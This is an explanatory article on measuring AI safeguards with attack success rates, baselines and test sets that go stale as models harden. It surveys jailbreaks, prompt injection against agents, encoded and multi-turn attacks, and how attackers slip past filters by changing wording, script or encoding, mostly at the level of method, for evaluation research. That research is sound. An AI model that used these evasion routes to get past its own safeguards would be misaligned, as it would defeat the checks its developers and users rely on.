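# Keeping AI safety test sets valid as the tested models change

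## What a safety test set measures and why it needs an unprotected baseline

A safety test set is a maintained collection of test cases, with scoring rules, for measuring how an AI system responds to harmful requests or attacks. Developers run these test sets before releasing a model, and outside researchers and government institutes run them to check how well the model's protections hold. Published test sets are usually called safety benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of these benchmarks and found that 170 test for known risks with triggers fixed in advance, and that 166 rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate.

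A fixed test set is attractive because anyone can rerun it a year later and compare the scores. But developers retrain models, add new filters and replace old versions, so a test set that exposed dozens of failures in last year's model may expose none in this year's. Whether the new score is still informative depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

### The parts of an evaluation

A test case is one prompt, conversation or task, plus a rule for what counts as an unsafe response. Many cases combine a harmful request with an attack, a way of presenting the request that makes the system more likely to comply. An attack on a chatbot's refusals is commonly called a jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally describe a jailbreak as a transformation that maps a base prompt to a new prompt in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In a prompt injection, the attacker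 plants instructions in a web page or document that the system reads while working for someone else.

The target system is the model that receives the test case, together with its settings, its standing instructions and any filters around it. The same model can therefore be part of different target systems. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the standing instructions include safety guidance, than through the programming interface without those instructions.

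The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is unsafe. Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot, and the owner has told it never to reveal that a cake's secret ingredient is cardamom. In one test case, a user claims to be the head baker and asks for the ingredient. The rule for this case counts a response as unsafe if a reader could name the ingredient from it. A flat refusal scores 0 and a reply that names cardamom scores 1. A reply that declines but mentions a spice in green pods that flavours Swedish buns also scores 1, because a reader could work out the ingredient. A judge that only searched for the word "cardamom" would give that reply 0. If the owner runs 100 such cases and 10 of them score 1, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10%.

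Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not always cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues work this out for a system whose true failure rate is α:

expected ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The true positive rate is the share of unsafe responses the judge catches, and the false positive rate is the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. In one example, two systems both fail on exactly half the cases, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed failures on the other, so it reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

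The number of tries matters at least as much. If a request has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe answer each time, and a tester counts a success when any of 392 tries works, the chance of success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison had used the best of 392 tries for one attack method but a single try for another. Developers' own results show the same effect. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model. Without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

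### Three claims that a score can support

Social scientists call a measurement valid when it measures what it purports to measure, and Chouldechova and colleagues apply the same standard to attack success rates. On that view no test case is valid or invalid by itself. A case is valid for a particular claim if its result could count for or against that claim, and people use attack success rates to back three rather different ones:

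- **Failure rate:** this system fails on x% of these cases.
- **Safeguard effect:** this safeguard stops x% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.
- **Comparison:** this system is safer than that one, or than its own predecessor.

A failure rate needs the least supporting evidence of any result. The tester runs the cases, the judge scores them, and the rate describes only those cases. Yu and colleagues complain that people routinely confuse resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. The cases still have to match their label, though. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that one published set lists as forbidden political requests. They found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a high failure rate on that list would not mean much.

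A comparison needs the same cases, the same way of counting attempts, a judge that errs equally on both systems, and a decision about which systems to compare. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card on attempts to hijack a browser agent, a model that operates a web browser for its user. Without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. Mythos Preview therefore looks much more resistant than Opus 4.8 when neither has safeguards, but less resistant when only Opus 4.8 has them. Differences in ability can also distort a comparison. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, cannot produce a weapon design, so an old model's low failure rate may only reflect its lack of knowledge. No agreed method exists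 for comparing safeguards across models, though GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* tries to provide one for its domain.

A safeguard effect is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and a score for the protected system alone cannot supply that.

### Finding the unprotected baseline

The test also needs an unprotected baseline, which is the same system with the safeguard under test removed, or the nearest available substitute. What the tester has to remove depends on where the safeguard is in the system.

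Some protections sit around the model, such as an input filter that screens requests before the model sees them and an output classifier that screens its replies. The tester can get a baseline for these simply by switching them off and running the same cases again. Anthropic already releases one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The Fable form has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested such filters against jailbreaks held back from the filters' training. The system refused 14% of the attempts without the filters and over 95% with them.

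Other protection is trained into the model itself. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody can switch it off afterwards. The natural baseline is a helpful-only model, which Sharma and colleagues describe as one optimized for helpfulness with no training toward harmlessness. Developers may have to build one specially, because training may not produce a version that is helpful but not yet trained to refuse. Outsiders testing a closed model usually cannot get a helpful-only version and have to use a reference model instead, meaning a different model with weaker refusals.

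How much that substitution affects the results depends on the safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, an open model chosen because it refuses little, and then on Llama 2, which refuses a lot. A guard model (a separate network that classifies requests and replies) blocked 96% of the prompts from the paper's main attack on both models. A probe that reads the model's internal activations blocked none of those prompts on Vicuna and 49% on Llama 2. So a reference model can be a fair substitute for testing a filter that only reads text, but it is a poor one for testing a safeguard that reads the model's activations.

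Testers who skip the baseline tend to credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the filter's fixed refusal message separately from the model's own refusals. When the filter read encoded attacks as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44 by itself, but a results table would normally show only the total.

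The baseline can also give the judge a standard for what counts as a breach. When Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack their filters, they compared the answers that got through with those of an unrestricted model. No participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of the unrestricted model's. Without that comparison, a judge could easily count a vague and useless answer as a breach.

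### Calculating the effect of a safeguard

With both rates in hand the calculation is short:

safeguard effect = 1 − (ASR with the safeguard ÷ baseline ASR)

If the bakery's chatbot gives away the ingredient in 40 of 100 cases with its filter off and in 10 with it on, the filter's effect is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. Anthropic's published figures for its browser agent show how this effect differs from a failure rate. The last two columns apply the formula to those figures.

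| Model | ASR, no safeguards | ASR, old safeguards | ASR, improved safeguards | Effect, old | Effect, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 22% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 22% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 8% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5% | 83% |

Opus 4.5 has the lowest failure rate in every column, but the old safeguards helped it least. The improved safeguards had the largest effect on the Sonnet models, although with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per figure, the gap between 86% and 83% is within sampling error. Anthropic's attacker adapts to each setup, so the attacks differ between columns and the ratio describes what an attacker achieves overall. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their guard model with both adapted and identical prompts. When the attacker took prompts developed against the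 bare model and adapted them further to the guard, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 3%. On 800 identical prompts, it fell from 73.5% to 1.4%. The formula gives similar results for the two tests, 96% and 98%, but they may not agree for another safeguard.

The formula assumes that the safeguard creates no new failures. Suppose *a* attacks succeed with or without the safeguard, *b* succeed only without it, and *c* succeed only with it. The share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguard stops is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The formula gives (*b* − *c*)/(*a* + *b*), which equals that share only when *c* is zero.

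This assumption is fair for a detector that can only block, since blocking a reply cannot make it unsafe. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, builds the assumption into its score, which counts only attacks that took control of the unprotected model and then got past the detector. Safeguards that alter what the model reads are less predictable. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one that scrambles several copies of each prompt and takes a vote over the answers. In 300 paired attempts, 43 attacks succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. The formula gives an effect of about 12%, but the safeguard stopped about 19% of the attacks that succeeded without it.

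Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, report a more extreme case, in which planted web pages feed false claims to a model that summarizes search results. On Llama 4 Scout, outcomes were worse with an IBM filter for 74 queries and better for 57. They attribute the harm to the filter removing honest passages that contradicted the false claim. That can explain only a small part of the 74, because by their count the filter removed under 1% of roughly 2,780 passages, perhaps twenty. Most of the changes in both directions probably come from ordinary variation between runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of responses changed when they repeated identical prompts, even with the randomness setting at its minimum. Before attributing changed outcomes to a safeguard, a tester should run the baseline twice to see how many change without it.

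Measuring safeguards one at a time does not reliably predict their combined effect either. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests testing components separately and then merging the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. When Alotaibi and Ahmed merged their separate results for six safeguards, they predicted an attack success rate (ASR) of 47%, but they measured 57% when they attacked all six together.

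A large effect may be worthless if the safeguard also blocks harmless queries. When Zheng and colleagues ran a fact-checking safeguard on Llama 4 Scout, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.4%, compared with 54.7% without it, a 99% reduction. But the safeguard also refused 98.4% of the queries that contained no attack. The researchers could see this only because the corpus included harmless queries.

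### Attacks that fail without the safeguard

In the bakery example, 60 of the 100 attacks fail even with the filter off, so they give no information about how many otherwise successful attacks the filter stops. That failure rate is realistic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt injection detectors, reports that 41% and 43% of its test attacks worked against two models with no other defence.

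The share of attacks a guard blocks doesn't show how much harm it prevents, because the unprotected model may give few harmful answers anyway. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, but it reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 7% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues had a guard that blocked all 100 requests it was given, but the model behind it answered just 3 of them without the guard. Another guard, placed in front of a more compliant model, cut the attack success rate from 60% to 2%, and that baseline was high enough to show the guard's worth.

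A low baseline also makes the estimate of the safeguards' effect unstable. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack worked on about 15 of 100 requests to the unprotected Llama 2, so a single changed outcome moves the calculated effect by almost seven points. If the baseline is zero, the effect can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero. VentureBeat reported such a case for Claude Opus 4.6, in a coding environment where all 200 injection attempts failed with no safeguards on. That result is useful to someone deciding whether to use the model for coding, because it is evidence that those attacks rarely succeed, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

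### Why safety tests wear out

Tests of ability, such as sets of mathematics problems, become less informative as models improve, but a developer who trains a model on the test questions is cheating. Developers run safety tests, by contrast, to find problems and fix them. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes safety evaluation as a way to find vulnerabilities and address them before deployment. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, AISI likewise asks developers to reassess their safeguards regularly and improve them as new jailbreaks appear.

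The filters that Sharma and colleagues built examined a model's outputs in isolation, and attackers found ways to exploit that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a replacement that reads each reply together with the conversation around it. Attacks that depended on the old weakness were very good test cases for the old filters but are likely to be poor ones for the replacement.

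Repairing the filter doesn't change the baseline, so the case can still show that the new filter stops something. Hardening changes the model so that it resists attacks that used to work on it, and a case whose attack no longer works without the filter can't show that any filter stops it. If the bakery's supplier retrains the chatbot until only 4 of the 100 attacks work with the filter off, the owner will see a better failure rate but will have only those four cases for judging new filters.

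## How test cases go stale as models harden and drift

After the supplier retrained the bakery's chatbot, it gave away the secret ingredient in 4 of 100 attacks with the filter off, down from 40. The owner knows about the retraining and can guess why the number fell. An outside tester often sees only the two numbers, which could have several quite different causes, including one that involves no change to the chatbot.

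### Why an attack success rate falls

Most people would assume that hardening is general, meaning that the developer trains the model against many kinds of attack and the model learns to refuse the underlying request however a user presents it. A bakery's chatbot hardened this way would withhold a secret ingredient both from someone who claims to be the head baker and from someone who asks for a poem about the recipe.

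A patch for one known wording can produce the same test score as a broader fix while giving much less protection. If the supplier trained the bakery's chatbot to refuse only people who claim to be the head baker, the test case that makes that claim stops working, but a user who claims to be the accountant may still get the answer. Developers can patch filters in the same narrow way. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that attackers get past filters by changing a message's formatting, script or language while keeping its meaning.

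Drift is harder to spot when it comes from a change that wasn't meant to improve safety. Perhaps the supplier retrained the chatbot to give shorter answers, and the new version cuts short the long role-plays in which the old version revealed the ingredient. The attack success rate falls by accident, and the next retraining could just as easily raise it again.

The supplier might also have put a new filter in front of the model without changing the model itself. The bakery's owner can switch off the filter she knows about, but someone who tests a chatbot through its website can't, and may not know a filter exists.

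The last cause is selection. If the tester chose the cases because each had worked once, some of them worked by luck, so the success rate will fall on the next run even if nobody has changed the model or its filters.

A tester can separate these causes by running attacks under different conditions. The table gives the result to expect when each cause acts alone.

| Cause of the fall | Same attacks, old model | Same attacks, new model with filters off | Reworded attacks, new model | Other kinds of attack, new model |
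|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hardening | Still work | Fail | Fail | Mostly fail |
| Patch for one wording | Still work | Fail | Work | Work as often as before |
| Drift with no safety aim | Still work | Fail | Hard to predict | Some work more often, some less |
| New filter | Still work | Work | Work if the filter misses the new wording | Work if the filter doesn't cover them |
| Selection | Work less often than when chosen | Work as often as on the old model | Work as often as on the old model | Work as often as on the old model |

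Drift is the hardest of these changes to confirm because hardening can also have uneven results. Recording how each attack failed helps to tell the two apart, since a pass-or-fail score counts either kind of failure as safe. A hardened model usually declines the request, whereas a drifted model may give an off-topic or muddled reply. Changed answers to ordinary questions also suggest drift. A model that memorised the test cases during training can look patched, because it refuses those cases but not similar ones.

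The score can also change because of the judge, so a tester should read some responses before looking for a cause in the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a set of prompts about hateful content, 94.3% of GPT-5.4's responses were rated safe, compared with 86.8% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

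In real releases, the causes overlap. OpenAI says it strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6, then put more work into the model's own refusals for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who could use only the finished products could not have told whether the filter or the model had improved.

Filters can hide a decline in a model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological misuse, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the filters off, an early variant rarely refused test requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused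 these requests throughout the assessment. A test of the production system alone would therefore have found no difference between the generations, although the model had lost most of its own resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

The same release had another slip. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted what both new models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A new version of a model may therefore be easier to jailbreak than the previous one.

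### When an old attack starts to work

An attack can fail because the model isn't capable enough to follow it. Some attacks put a harmful request into a cipher or bury it in a long puzzle. A weak model can't work out the request and replies with nonsense, which the judge scores as safe. A more capable successor may easily work out the request and answer it.

For attacks of this kind, the attack success rate is the product of two quantities:

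ASR = share of attacks the model can follow × share of those it complies with

Suppose an old model decodes 5% of a set of encoded requests and complies with 60% of those, for an attack success rate of 3%. The new model decodes 95% and complies with 20% of those, for a rate of 19%. The risk has risen, because attackers can now use a cipher that rarely worked before. But the increase comes from better decoding, not neglected refusal training, since the new model complies with decoded requests at a third of the old model's rate.

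To tell whether a model is refusing a request or can't decode it, the tester can send harmless requests in the same cipher. If the old model can't give the boiling point of water when asked in cipher, its failure to answer harmful questions in that cipher isn't evidence of good training. The same check works when the rate of harmful answers falls, because a model that has become worse at decoding will fail on the harmless requests too.

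A filter may become inadequate when the model it protects is replaced, even if the filter itself stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' filter blocked fewer than a third of encoded attacks when it read them in encoded form. This does no harm as long as the model can't decode the messages either, but it starts to matter once a new model can. This is a good reason to keep some attacks that have never worked in the test set.

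### Cases chosen because they worked once

People who build test sets tend to keep the attacks that work, which can make a model look safer on a retest even if it hasn't changed. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts on a model, and each has a 30% chance of getting an unsafe response on any try. About 300 succeed, and the tester keeps only those, so the recorded success rate on the new set is 100%. A month later, the tester reruns the set on the same model. Each prompt still has a 30% chance, so about 90 of the 300 succeed, or 30%. If the developer had released an update in between, it could have claimed that the update stopped 70% of known attacks, even if the update had no effect on them.

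Real prompts differ in how reliably they work, which makes the fall smaller. If *p* is a prompt's chance of success on one try, the tester keeps the prompt with probability *p*, and it then works again with probability *p*. Across the whole pool:

expected rate on the rerun = average of *p*² ÷ average of *p*

Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts work 10% of the time and the other half work 50% of the time, so the average is still 30%. The tester keeps about 50 of the weaker prompts and 250 of the stronger ones. About 130 of those 300 work on the rerun, or 43%. The rate stays at 100% only if every prompt works either always or never.

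The remedy takes little work as long as the old model is still available. The tester discards the results of the run that selected the cases, runs the old model on those cases again, and compares the new model's results with the old model's results from the second run.

Rerunning the test does not remove a second bias, which comes from choosing prompts that one model is known to fail. If an old and a new model each consistently fail on 300 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated, they are equally safe on these prompts. But on a set built from the old model's 300 failures, the old model will fail every prompt however often the tester reruns it, while the new model will fail only about 90, or 30%. A set built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result. A fair comparison therefore needs cases from both models' failures, or attackers who put the same effort into each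 model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that recent models performed almost perfectly on the company's standard set of requests for disallowed content, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Test builders select hard cases to avoid this saturation, in which nearly all tested systems get the same top score and the test no longer separates them. A set of known jailbreaks was also nearly saturated. GPT-5's reasoning model gave safe responses 99.5% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the category, and its predecessor o3 had already done so 98.5% to 99.5% of the time.

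OpenAI moved to a harder set called Production Benchmarks, which contains many-turn conversations modelled on difficult ones from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it also replaced the known jailbreaks with simulated attackers that adapt during a conversation. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says it built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

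Failure rates on a hard test set can be much higher than those in real use. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe responses to 17.8% of the harassment cases in the hard set. When OpenAI had the model write new final replies for a broad sample of real conversations, it estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially break the harassment policy, which is roughly 300 times lower. The first figure is a share of harassment test cases, while the second is a share of all sampled turns. Most conversations have nothing to do with harassment, so the second figure would be small even for a model that handled harassment badly. OpenAI also describes the method behind the second figure as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Neither figure measures how likely GPT-5.5 is to mishandle a typical request for harassing content, though readers are likely to interpret the 17.8% that way.

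OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more direct about how selection affects comparisons between models. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI instructed attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then ran the resulting prompts on Astra and two predecessors. The predecessors refused less often, which OpenAI says is expected because it designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models. Some of Astra's lead on this set must therefore come from how OpenAI chose the prompts, and the refusal rates alone can't show how much.

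OpenAI did take one precaution, drawing half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. This tests whether Astra merely learned to recognise the attackers it had trained against, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, because that attacker also targeted earlier models. A separate test in the same card gives better evidence of general hardening. Its simulated attackers adapt their strategy to the model they face over several turns, so each model faces attacks suited to its own weaknesses. Astra still did better than its predecessors.

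### Measuring a safeguard on ten attacks

Suppose a developer tests a filter with the same 200 attacks in two different years and hardens the underlying model in between.

| | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed without the filter | 160 (80%) | 10 (5%) |
| Attacks that succeed with the filter | 16 (8%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Estimated safeguard effect | 90% | 90% |
| 95% interval for the effect | 84–94% | 60–98% |

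The estimated effect is the same both times, because the filter lets through one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The later estimate is much less certain, since it rests on ten attacks. These intervals come from Wilson's method, a standard way to put a range around a proportion:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of otherwise successful attacks, *p* is the share of them that get through (0.1 in both years), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval for *p* is 6% to 16% with *n* = 160, and 2% to 40% with *n* = 10. Subtracting these bounds from 100% gives the intervals in the table.

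The method, like the formula for the effect, assumes that the filter creates no new failures. If the tester can't match the two runs case by case and has to treat them as independent samples, the later interval widens to about 23–99%, while the first year's interval hardly changes.

The rate with the filter on fell from 8% to 0.5%, but it was a tenth of the baseline rate in both years, so the whole improvement came from the model. A news report or a company's summary would probably give only the rate with the filter on, and a reader would reasonably but wrongly infer that the filter had become sixteen times better at stopping attacks.

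The filter could even have become much worse without anyone noticing. If it now stopped only 60% of otherwise successful attacks, four would get through and the headline rate would be 2%, still far below the original 8%. Even with no filter, the rate would be 5%, and the system would still look safer than it did in the first year.

The two 90% figures may not measure the same ability. The ten attacks that still work are the ones that hardening didn't stop, so they could easily be unusual. Perhaps they are all in one language, or all depend on long conversations. A filter that stops nine of them might stop a larger or smaller share of the 150 that no longer work.

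Running more attacks of the same kind would narrow the interval, but at a baseline success rate of 5%, the developer would need 3,200 attacks to get 160 that succeed without the filter. New attacks that succeed more often give more evidence per attempt, but someone has to invent them.

Small test sets have a related problem when every attack fails. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Two systems could therefore both score zero on such a set even if one was several times easier to attack than the other.

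### Old attacks and newly built ones

When an old set of attacks no longer works on a new model, the most direct way to check whether the model has become harder to attack in general is to build new attacks for it. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early test of this kind in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers prompt injection against agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the attacker's planted instructions.

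CAISI used AgentDojo, an open testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. This version of Sonnet resisted the attacks from earlier tests far better than its predecessor had, and it was among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results.

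Staff from CAISI and the UK's AISI then used a random subset of the office tasks to develop attacks specifically for this model, and measured success on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had designed them for the office.

The held-out tasks mattered because selection would have inflated the attacks' scores on the tasks the team used to develop them. The result is strong evidence that the 11% reflected resistance to particular attacks rather than to hijacking in general. It doesn't show whether the October version was safer overall than the one before it, which would require testing both with equally determined attacks. A model that can be hijacked only by attacks that specialists built for it may still be an improvement on one that can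 be hijacked by a published attack.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The smaller rise means that some attacks work on nearly every try and others almost never do. A tester who keeps whatever worked once should therefore still expect the success rate to fall on the rerun, but by less than the drop from 100% to 30% in the simple example.

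About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a much larger test, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success is weak evidence that a model is easy to hijack. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

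When the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but attacks that beat the less resistant models were much less likely to work on the more resistant ones. This helps explain why attacks collected from last year's weaker models will mostly fail on this year's stronger ones. Attacks that beat the strongest available model should stay useful for longer. They can also expose flaws in weaker models, though a ranking based on them would be biased against the model they targeted.

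Tests on later models show the same pattern. *A Safety Report* compares five models, including GPT-5.2, and found that the models often resisted fixed attack templates but were highly susceptible to attacks that broke a harmful goal into steps over several turns. Under the most effective attack, GPT-5.2 stayed safe 82% of the time, the best worst-case score of the five, while Grok 4.1 Fast stayed safe 4% of the time.

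GPT-6 Astra's results on prompt injection depend heavily on the age and origin of the attacks. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. The share of OpenAI's own automated attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks it had selected from its public competitions in early 2026, allowing up to 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

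From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold on OpenAI's automated test and about threefold on Gray Swan's. The extra attempts explain some of the difference. OpenAI also used automated attackers from the same programme in Astra's training, which probably makes Astra's result on OpenAI's test look better than it should. Gray Swan's attacks are also biased, because competitors found them before Astra's release and so couldn't look for its particular weaknesses. Astra also ran with its safeguards on, so the 8.5% applies to the model and its safeguards together. Astra is very likely harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

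### When a failed attack is good news

A developer could fairly object that a test set full of failed attacks is a sign of success rather than a problem, and that people who use the chatbot don't care whether the model or a filter protected them.

The objection is right about the deployed system and the attacks in the set. Unskilled attackers are most likely to copy attacks that have circulated online for a year, and stopping those attacks prevents real harm. The tester should still confirm that the system answers harmless requests. If new attacks also fail after people have put serious effort into building them, the system's resistance extends beyond the old set.

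Old attacks also remain useful for checking that a weakness has not come back. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra to check for this. The regressions in GPT-6.2 a few months later show why such checks are worthwhile. A case that every current model passes can still reveal a weakness in a later one. This use needs no unprotected baseline, because it only tests whether the attack works again.

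A good result on existing tests can mislead someone who uses it to judge a particular safeguard or to predict how the system will handle new attacks. The early GPT-6.2 Astra variant had a perfect record on SecureBio's screening requests as long as its filters were on, but that record did not show how the model would behave if an attacker got past them. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked fairly secure to anyone who ran only the existing attacks.

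## Re-baselining: resetting the comparison and linking old scores to new ones

The bakery's owner now has only four working attacks for judging a new filter. She could collect new attacks or change what she compares the filter with. Re-baselining means remeasuring or replacing the comparison system, then restating scores against the new result. The word covers three different jobs, so a tester who reports a "new baseline" should say which they did.

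Rerunning the old baseline means testing the same model on the same attacks at a later date. Suppose the owner runs last year's chatbot again with the filter off, and it gives away the ingredient in 33 attacks instead of 40. Since the chatbot hasn't changed, the difference must come from chance, the judge or the settings, and this year's figures probably contain errors of a similar size.

Replacing the baseline with a newer model helps buyers see how a product compares with today's alternatives. But "half as many failures as the baseline" then refers to a different standard than it did the year before, so a graph that joins the two years is misleading.

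Restating past scores means recalculating old results by the new method, so that old and new results share a scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, restated every published result when it moved to version 4.1.1 of its index of model ability. The largest increase was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. Scores that readers had written down before the change no longer matched the published ones. Restating is possible only if the tester kept the underlying results, not just the grades, or can still run the old systems.

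### Grading against a group of recent models

The documentation page *Calibration* describes how garak, an open-source security scanner for language models, resets its comparison. Its developers first choose a group of models, which they call a bag. They want recent models in three size bands, from 1 billion parameters to over 100 billion, with no more than two from any provider. They prefer open-weight models, which they can run themselves.

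They then run the scanner's probes on every model in the bag. A probe is a set of attacks of one kind, and one or more detectors judge the responses. For each pair of probe and detector, the developers calculate the average pass rate, meaning the share of attacks that fail, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the models' pass rates spread around that average. A user who scans a new model gets a Z-score for each pair:

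Z = (target's pass rate − bag's average pass rate) ÷ bag's standard deviation

garak treats a Z-score near zero as average, above +1 as much better than average and below −1 as much worse. If the bag averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target with an 80% pass rate scores +1. Suppose the developers then replace the bag with stronger models that average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The same 80% now scores −2, although the target hasn't changed a single response.

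When every model in the bag gets the same pass rate, the standard deviation is zero and the Z-score can't be calculated. The developers therefore set a minimum standard deviation. With a minimum of 2 percentage points, for example, a target that passes 99% of a probe on which the whole bag passed 100% would score −0.5. The minimum also prevents trivial differences from producing very large Z-scores.

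Nearly saturated probes still pose a related problem. If nine of the ten models in a bag pass 100% of a probe and the tenth passes 60%, the average is 96% and the standard deviation is 12 points. A target with a perfect record then scores only +0.33, the highest possible score. On a probe like this, a Z-score can show that a model is unusually weak but not that it is unusually strong. The usual rule that about two-thirds of models fall between −1 and +1 also fails, because it assumes that pass rates follow a bell curve. The developers run a statistical test to see how closely the pass rates fit one.

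According to the calibration page, old models in the bag make the standard too easy, but replacing them often makes it hard to compare one scan with another. The developers have chosen to give up comparability between versions. A second page, garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, warns that no score from the scanner is stable over time and that this is intentional. It also warns that a newer version will most likely produce a worse score for the same target. Overall scores are comparable only when the version and configuration match, and the scanner prints a checksum that reveals some mismatches. A company that updates the scanner between two annual tests should therefore expect its score to fall even if its product is unchanged.

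### AILuminate's reference system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, compares each system with a single reference score instead of a group average. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe how it works. They consider only accessible models, which they define as models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. They find the two accessible models with the fewest unsafe responses and use the worse of those two scores as the reference. A system's grade depends mostly on this ratio:

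ratio = system's share of unsafe responses ÷ reference's share of unsafe responses

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe responses, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

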